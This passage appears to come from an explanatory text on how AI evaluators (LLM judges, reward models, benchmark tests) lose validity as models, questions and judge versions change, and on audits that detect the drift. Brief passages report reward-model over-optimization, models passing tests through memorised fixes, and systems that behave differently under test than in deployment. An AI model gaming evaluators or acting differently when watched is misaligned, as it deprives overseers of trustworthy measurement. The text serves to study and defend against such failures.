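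In theory, training can leave the average truth at each score unchanged for any one question, as best-of-n does. The formula in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes an ideal form of training that would do this, because it multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends only on its score. But real training adjusts weights that affect all of a model's outputs at once. It can favour one output over another with the same score, and a kind of output that was too rare to appear in any test can become common.

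The best-known experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), optimizing hard enough against an imperfect reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) eventually lowered performance as measured by a stronger reference reward model. This happened with both training and best-of-n. Because best-of-n can lower true quality without changing the true quality that a given score corresponds to, a fall in true quality doesn't show that this relationship has changed. Showing that requires comparing the true quality of outputs from before and after training that received the same score. Range-GRPO, the training method that keeps its map fixed while the model learns, depends on the result of that comparison.

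### Newer systems

Replacing the system also changes the outputs, even if nobody trained the new one against the evaluator. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects judges trained on labelled examples. They sorted nine models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model and trained judges to pick the right one. A judge got credit only if it picked the right answer whichever answer came first.

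Training three base models on weak models' answers, each with three methods, produced nine judges. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on strong models' answers to the same questions. Every pair contained one right answer and one wrong one, so the drop came from a change in the judges' error rates rather than in the base rate.

Outdated training doesn't seem to explain all of this loss. The three base models, before any training as judges, also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points when they moved from weak models' answers to strong ones'. Their average loss was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Stronger models' answers seem to be harder to judge whether or not a judge has been trained, perhaps because their mistakes are more convincing.

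Training on the right kind of answers still mattered. Judges trained on strong models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than judges trained on weak models' answers. Eight of these nine judges also did better on strong answers than on weak ones, the reverse of the pattern before training. The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the judges trained on weak answers lost at most 1.8 points and retraining gained between 1.3 and 4.4.

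New questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. On mathematics, 17 of 18 judges were less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on questions that had not appeared in their training than on new answers to questions that had. A company that measures a judge's error rates on its training questions will therefore tend to underestimate the error rates in deployment.

Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on weak answers and trained them further on strong ones. On strong answers, these updated judges were 3.7 to 4.3 points less accurate than judges trained on strong answers from scratch, and one had not improved at all. The gap between that judge's accuracy on weak and strong answers had narrowed because it had become worse on the weak ones. These figures are evidence against the paper's conclusion that further training removes most of the benefit of starting again. Constant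 error rates would produce similar accuracy on old and new systems, but a judge with similar accuracy on both can still be a poor one.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest judge had 24 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for current judges. But the general problem is not limited to trained judges, since Fiedler found large differences between systems with judges that had no such training.

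### New versions of the evaluator

A change of evaluator is easier to study because researchers can give the old and new versions the same outputs to evaluate. *LLM Judges as Raters* did this with 977 Brazilian exam essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. All the judges used the same instructions and marked every essay three times.

| Change of version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
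| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Because the essays were the same, each change is entirely a change in bias. The assumptions of constant bias and constant error rates must therefore both have failed. The assumption of constant score meaning almost certainly failed too, because anyone using the old map would interpret a general drop in marks as worse essays. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would have seen an apparent decline of 133 points, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks.

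The direction of the change in severity was unpredictable even within one family, as Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. Agreement with human marks also clearly changed in four of the five cases, so a new version changes more than the general level of the marks. The expected result was "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same. Some of the change may have come from the software of the commercial platform that ran the models, instead of the models themselves, but this matters little to a user, who gets both together.

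This cause is also the cheapest to remedy. If the company still has its 1,000 labelled test answers, it can run the new version on them and remeasure its bias, its error rates and what its scores mean without buying new labels. It should keep the old version's scores, because the old version may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did partway through the essay study.

Detecting a change between two versions of an evaluator requires no labels, because an essay's true quality cancels out when you compare the marks both versions give it. In simulations, marking the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays.

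Correcting a judge's average mark does not correct its individual marks. With a pass mark of 600, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judging by the human marks. After a constant shift based on 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% of all essays and wrongly passed 16%. A constant shift may also fit some levels of essay quality better than others. On four sets of English essays with two independent human markers, judges were relatively harsher on better essays in two sets, relatively harsher on weaker essays in one, and showed neither pattern in the other. A correction from an old test could therefore be wrong for a stronger group of writers.

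### Program tests that reject correct solutions

Program tests judge the same code much more consistently than a language model does, but they can still be wrong, and their errors can matter more as systems improve. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the problem and the code, writes a patch, and succeeds if the patch passes hidden tests. Many of these tests came with the original human fix.

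OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

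The audit covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests cause failures, so they are probably more common among these problems than in the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems. If the 362 problems outside the audit were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. If they were all faulty, it would be 88.8%, which is hard to believe because o3 regularly passed their tests. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark is flawed. Even the audit's lower limit is above that range, so either the two use different standards for a flaw or at least one of them is wrong.

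A fixed set of faulty tests lowers the scores of better models more. Suppose the tests for 16.4% of the problems reject every correct patch, the other tests judge every patch correctly, and each model solves the same share of both kinds of problem. A model that truly solves half of the problems scores 41.8%, and faulty tests account for 14% of its failures. A model that truly solves 95% scores 79.4%, and faulty tests account for 76% of its failures. The tests' error rates are the same for both models, but the bias grows from about −8 points to about −16.

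An evaluator's error rates can also differ between models if some have seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the human fix or specific details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally capable programmer without that information could write a correct patch and fail. On such tests, sensitivity is higher for models trained on the project's history, which violates the assumption that error rates are constant across models.

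OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and some of the flaws can raise scores. Human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The best score on the benchmark was 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so they can't all be treated as automatic failures.

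### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Whether program tests are too strict or too lenient depends on the reference label. OpenAI asked whether a patch did what the problem described. A software team may care more about whether the project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, would accept the patch.

METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI systems without knowing who or what had written them. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points lower than the rate at which patches passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had once accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this, which reduced the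 gap to 24.2 points. Some rejected patches were merely untidy, but others did not fix the problem or broke other code.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one problem. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI examined the problems that were hardest for a strong model, while METR's maintainers judged whether patches were good enough to merge, which a functionally correct patch may not be. With only 27 problems, METR's result is also compatible with a rate as high as about 19%.

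The AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review, so the gap does not mean that the systems were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR suggests that better instructions might fix many of the faults. A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found a starker contrast on 18 real tasks from two projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the patches METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

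Subtracting the 24-point gap from a newer model's test score would work only if the bias were constant, and METR's results don't settle whether it is. The gap grew by an estimated 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. For only the models that set a record when they came out, the estimate was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the gap appeared to shrink. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

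Maintainers' acceptance is an imperfect label too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 maintainer-accepted changes that AI coding agents had written to make software faster. On the main workload, nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Acceptance may also depend on who wrote the code. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they were to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed automated checks. For changes that restructure existing code, 146 reviewers gave a lower rating when the author was an AI system, and 21 gave a higher one. METR's maintainers did not know who had written the code. In a workplace where reviewers do know, the same patch could get a different reference label even though it passes the same tests.

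### Systems that behave differently under test

A system that behaves well in tests and badly in deployment poses a separate problem. Its true quality falls, but the evaluator may still misjudge good and bad outputs at the same rates as in testing. If so, using those rates to correct the live scores would reveal the fall. Test results alone may not reveal it, however accurate the evaluator is. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves limits on what tests can reveal about systems whose behaviour depends on conditions that are rare in testing and common in deployment. For example, if such a condition occurs in one test case in 1,000, a random test of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it.

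## Checking the assumption with labels from deployment

The company can check whether changes like these have broken a stability assumption by having experts label a random sample of its live answers. Suppose it has assumed constant score meaning, so it predicts that 81.8% of passes and 17.6% of fails are good. For each sampled answer, it subtracts the prediction from the expert's label, which is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, to get the residual. A good answer that passed has a residual of +0.182, and a bad answer that passed has one of −0.818.

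Averaged over all live answers, the residual equals the error in the company's estimate:

average residual = θ_D − average prediction

If 30% of live answers are good and the company's estimate was 48.4%, the residuals average −0.184. The residual test checks whether the average in the labelled sample is further from zero than chance would explain. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) recommends running it separately for each system, period or group of users that a team wants to evaluate.

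### How many labels the test needs

The cost depends on the standard deviation of the residuals, σ, and on the smallest shift worth detecting, δ. For a test at the usual 5% significance level to detect a shift of δ 80% of the time, the company needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

If σ is 0.45 and δ is 0.05, n is 7.84 × 81, or about 635 labels. Halving the shift quadruples the number.

| Shift to detect | Labels needed when σ = 0.45 |
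|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 635 |
| 0.02 | 3,970 |

A more accurate evaluator leaves smaller residuals, so auditing it takes fewer labels. In the company's test data σ was 0.38, which would reduce the number of labels needed from 635 to about 460.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per system. If σ is 0.45, the check can reliably detect a shift of about 18 points with 50 labels and about 9 points with 200. Even with 200 labels, it would miss a five-point shift about two times in three. Their reference labels were scores on a scale, which usually vary less than pass/fail labels, so the same number of labels may detect smaller shifts in their setting.

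One audit can check all three assumptions. Suppose experts label 635 random live answers and find that 31% are good, with an interval of about 27% to 35%. That result contradicts the estimates of 42% and 48.4% but fits the 30% estimate, which assumes constant error rates. The company can also use these labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity to within about four points each, and so check whether those rates stayed the same or changed in ways that offset each other.

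The sample has to be random. In many fields, labels exist only where an earlier decision allowed them. For example, lenders learn only whether approved borrowers repay, and hospitals learn only the results of tests that doctors ordered. Ulichney and Coston correct for this by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, which ones have labels is as good as random. They note that this assumption cannot be tested directly from the data either. A company that labels only the answers customers complain about would need the same assumption, and a sample of difficult cases can mislead in the way Crayton found. The company can still sample some kinds of answer more heavily if it records each answer's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly.

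### Why a passed test may mean little

A small audit can pass because it has too few labels to detect a shift. Suppose the company labels 100 answers and the residuals average −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.05. The interval includes zero, so the shift is not statistically significant. But it also extends to −0.13, so the estimate could be as much as 13 points too high.

A large audit, by contrast, can detect errors too small to affect most decisions. With 10,000 labels, an average residual of −0.012, or about one point, would be statistically significant. A failed test also doesn't prove that the meaning of the scores has changed, because the residuals include any error in the original map. The company fitted its map to 1,000 test labels, which leaves the estimate uncertain by about 2.5 points even if nothing has changed.

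A better rule is to set a tolerated margin in advance and accept the map only if the whole interval lies inside it. With a margin of five points, the audit of 100 answers fails and the audit of 10,000 passes. This rule takes more labels because the company has to show that the error is small. If σ is 0.45 and the map is exactly right, an audit needs about 850 labels to have an 80% chance of passing.

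The margin should depend on the decision that the estimate will inform. If the company would withdraw its assistant only when fewer than 40% of answers were good, an estimate of 48.4% leaves room for an error of about eight points, and 330 labels would be enough. The company should choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could always pick one just wide enough to pass.

### Errors that cancel in the average

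The average residual can be zero even when the map is wrong for every kind of answer. Suppose the map underrates billing answers by ten points and overrates technical answers by ten, and live traffic contains equal numbers of each. The residuals average zero, and the overall estimate is right. If technical questions then grow to 80% of traffic, the map overestimates quality by six points, although neither kind of answer has changed.

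Errors at different scores can cancel as well, as in Afrin and Shihab's example of a judge whose two scores swapped meanings.

To detect such errors, the company has to test each group separately. Detecting a ten-point error takes about 160 labels for billing answers and another 160 for technical answers. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest dividing the sample into tenths by score. With 635 labels, each tenth has about 64, enough to detect an error of roughly 16 points. Ten tests at the 5% level would also raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so each test needs a stricter threshold, which requires more labels.

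### Fitting one map and auditing it on each system

Landesberg and Narayan turn the residual test into a rule. A team fits a map from score to truth on one system's labels, then audits the map on a small labelled sample from every other system. The team uses the map for each system where it passes, and otherwise either fits a new map with that system's labels or declines to report a figure for the system's quality.

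They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each answered by five systems. The first was Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied the labels for the map, and the second was a repeat run of the same model. The third was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth was the 70B model instructed to imagine parallel universes and pick the most helpful response, and the fifth was the same model instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap judge, graded every response.

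The reference labels came from GPT-5, which received the same marking instructions as the judge. No person labelled the responses. The experiment therefore measures how well a cheap model's marks can predict an expensive model's marks, and any mistake the two models share counts as correct.

In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals around the judge's raw average never contained GPT-5's average, because they allow only for sampling noise and the raw marks were typically wrong by 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. The map reduced this error to 0.023, but intervals that treated the map as exact still contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the number of prompts and labels. Coverage reached about 95% when the researchers refitted the map in each of 2,000 resamples and added the average residual to the estimate. These coverage figures exclude the misleading system.

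In the audit, the map passed for the repeat run, the larger model and the unusual prompt. It failed for the misleading system, which it overrated by 31 points out of 100 (an average residual of −0.31). With σ at 0.45, only about 17 labels would be needed to detect a shift of that size, but real changes to a product are rarely so extreme.

Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the misleading system still ranked last, because its corrected value of about 0.48 was well below the others' 0.75. But if 0.48 is the corrected value, the map's estimate was 0.79, which would have ranked the misleading system first. With the worst system ranked first, at most 60% of pairs of systems could have been in the right order, but the map ordered over 90% correctly. The 0.48 is therefore more likely to be the uncorrected estimate.

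A second experiment used programming problems, with actual test results as the reference labels. The judge, GPT-4o mini, estimated the probability that each program would pass. The map came from GPT-4o's programs, 87.4% of which passed, and it failed the audit for two of the four other systems. These were a system that wrote deliberately faulty programs, with an average residual of −0.28, and GPT-4o mini itself, with an average residual of −0.065.

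Landesberg and Narayan attribute the GPT-4o mini result to the judge grading its own work, but a simpler explanation is that the judge's scores contained little information about code, where its J averaged only 0.05. A map built on such scores returns nearly the same figure for any system, so it overrates any system worse than the one it was built from. GPT-4o mini's programs passed 80.9% of the time, and the residual of −0.065 means the map predicted 87.4%, exactly GPT-4o's pass rate. For the same reason, the two systems that passed the check are weak evidence that the map carries over, since both were GPT-4o with different prompts and had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%.

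Audits also reduce the savings from using a cheap judge. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, labelling all the responses cost about $55, while scoring them with the judge and labelling 5% of one system's responses cost $4.05, a saving of about 14-fold. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that audits add 10% to 20% to the cost at first. At their prices, that would pay for roughly 45 to 90 labels for each of the other four systems. With 635 labels for each, the total would be about $9.60 and the saving would be less than sixfold.

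### Why an audit does not end extrapolation

By labelling a random sample of live answers, the company can estimate the share that are good, for the period and population the sample covers, without assuming anything about its evaluator. With 635 labels, it would know the share to within about four percentage points, and prediction-powered inference could use the live scores to narrow that margin. The estimate would not depend on whether the old map carried over.

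The company usually wants to know about later periods too. Suppose an audit in March finds that 30% of answers are good, sensitivity and specificity are still 0.90 and 0.70, and the mean score is 0.48. By June the mean score has risen to 0.54, and the company has no new labels. Assuming constant error rates since March gives an estimate of 40% good answers in June, constant bias gives 36%, and constant score meaning gives 33%. These estimates are closer together than before because the score has moved less from the audit's more recent starting point, but the company still has to choose among them.

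It also has to extrapolate to any group the audit could not include. If some customers do not allow staff to read their conversations, a random sample of the remaining conversations provides no direct evidence about theirs.

Repeated audits provide evidence about how stable the map's error is. Suppose the company labels 160 random answers every month and applies the same map each time. Sampling noise alone would give the monthly average residuals a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If their standard deviation is instead 6 points, the map's true error must vary from month to month with a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, since 6² − 3.6² is roughly 4.8². The company could use that figure to decide how much drift to allow for between audits, although a sudden change, such as a new model, could shift the error more than any change recorded so far.

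### Learning from past launches

A company that has launched many changes can check whether the relationship between the automatic score and the real outcome has been stable across launches. For each launch, it needs the change in score and the change in outcome, measured in a live experiment that randomly assigned users to the old or new version. It can then check whether larger improvements in score have gone with larger improvements in outcome.

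Checking whether score changes predict outcome changes across launches is different from checking whether the evaluator agrees with people about individual answers. Schultzberg proves that a score can fully account for a change's effect on users within every launch without predicting outcomes across launches. In his example, a higher score helps users in half of the launches and harms them in the other half. Score changes can also predict outcome changes perfectly across launches even though the score does not account for the effect within any of them.

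To apply the historical relationship to a new launch, the company must assume that past launches and the new one are random draws from the same population of changes (exchangeability). Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. It is another stability assumption, about how changes in score relate to changes in outcome.

Mixing different kinds of launch can badly violate the assumption. Suppose prompt edits tend to lower both score and outcome, model replacements tend to raise both, and the score doesn't predict the outcome within either kind. The pooled record will still show a strong relationship, because model replacements tend to have both higher scores and higher outcomes than prompt edits. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation, R², is 0 within each kind and 0.81 overall. Records can also be misleading if the company ran experiments only on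 changes that had passed an earlier check. In one of his examples, the usual analysis of such a record gives an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6.

The comparison also has to correct for measurement noise, because each launch's changes in score and outcome are only estimates. In Schultzberg's main example, the true R² is 0.6 but the noisy estimates have an R² of 0.24. Subtracting the known sampling variances recovers the true R² on average. Even with an R² of 0.6, if the team wants at most a 10% chance that a change it ships is not an improvement, it can ship the 14% of changes with the largest score gains and drop the 6% with the largest losses, but it must test the other 80% in experiments.

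Schultzberg applied the method to headline experiments from Upworthy, a media site that had shown random groups of readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected R² was 0.023. Noise would have reduced the observed R² only to about 68% of its true value, so it was not the main reason the R² was low. The rule for shipping without an experiment required a score gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no headline qualified.

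This result shows that a precisely measured score can have almost no bearing on the outcome a team cares about. It does not rule out that language models can predict clicks, because the judge was rating clarity, and a vague headline may attract more clicks than a clear one. Each of the ten types of headline change had only 9 to 27 examples, too few to establish whether the score worked for any particular type.

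### How acting on scores hides later drift

A team that runs experiments only on doubtful changes has no outcomes for the changes it ships based on their scores alone. Schultzberg proves that the experiments it does run are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the untested changes, so the team cannot determine that rate by analyzing them.

In one simulation, the relationship between score and outcome broke partway through, so that gains in score beyond a certain point made the outcome worse. The simulated team continued to ship about 19 of every 150 candidate changes, and 31% of those it shipped were harmful, although its rule was meant to keep that share to at most 10%. Monitoring the remaining experiments detected the break in only 1.7% of runs.

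The remedy is to audit a random share of the changes that the rule would ship anyway, by running an experiment on each. With an audit rate of 40%, the same monitoring method detected the break in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 rounds, with about eight audits a round and about 27 in all. Harmful changes shipped after the break fell from 59 per run to 23. The audits do not delay a launch, because the team can release the change to most users while a small group keeps the old version. A lower audit rate would also work, but more slowly, and a subtler break would take longer to detect whatever the audit rate.

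Adding the audit results to the historical record and re-estimating the rule worked less well than testing the audit results for a break. Re-estimating left 31 harmful changes per run, and a larger share of the changes it shipped were harmful than with no audits.

The same problem arises when a company withholds answers that its evaluator fails. If experts then label only the answers customers receive, the company can no longer check its assumption that 17.6% of fails are good. Fails are 52% of live answers, so if the true figure rose to 37.6%, the estimate for the assistant as a whole would be more than ten points too low, and the company could not detect the error from the residuals among passes. The audit therefore has to include a random sample of the withheld answers.

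### Checks that need no new labels

Several cheaper checks can run continuously between audits, but each detects only certain kinds of change.

| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring a fixed set of anchor items | A change in the evaluator | Changes in the questions or the system |
| Tracking the distribution of live scores | Changes that raise, lower or spread out the scores | Changes in quality that leave the scores alone |
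| Counting live scores outside the labelled range | Scores for which the map has no evidence | Changes in what scores within the range mean |
| Comparing two evaluators | Mistakes that only one of them makes | Mistakes they share |

Anchor items are outputs that the company has the evaluator rescore at intervals to check whether its scoring has changed, much as the Brazilian essays exposed differences between judge versions. Landesberg and Narayan suggest comparing the old and new rankings of the items. The company should also compare average scores, because the rankings would stay the same if the judge became harsher by the same amount on everything. Even if every score stayed the same, the company would not learn how the evaluator treats a new assistant's style. Unchanged scores would also be uninformative if the judge's developer had trained a later version on those items.

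Landesberg and Narayan set the range check to warn when more than 5% of live scores fall outside the labelled range. Below that level, those scores can shift the estimate by at most five points, provided the true values always lie between 0 and 1. The check doesn't help with a pass/fail evaluator, because both of its possible scores appear in the test. If scores are more fine-grained, the check can be extended to regions with few labels. In the programming experiment, 31% of the deliberately faulty programs scored below the 10th percentile of the labelled system's programs. This warning was visible before anyone tested the programs.

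An alarm from any of these checks is a good reason to bring the next audit forward, but the lack of one doesn't justify postponing it, because a break may not set off an alarm. In Schultzberg's simulation, for example, the distribution of score changes was the same before and after the break.
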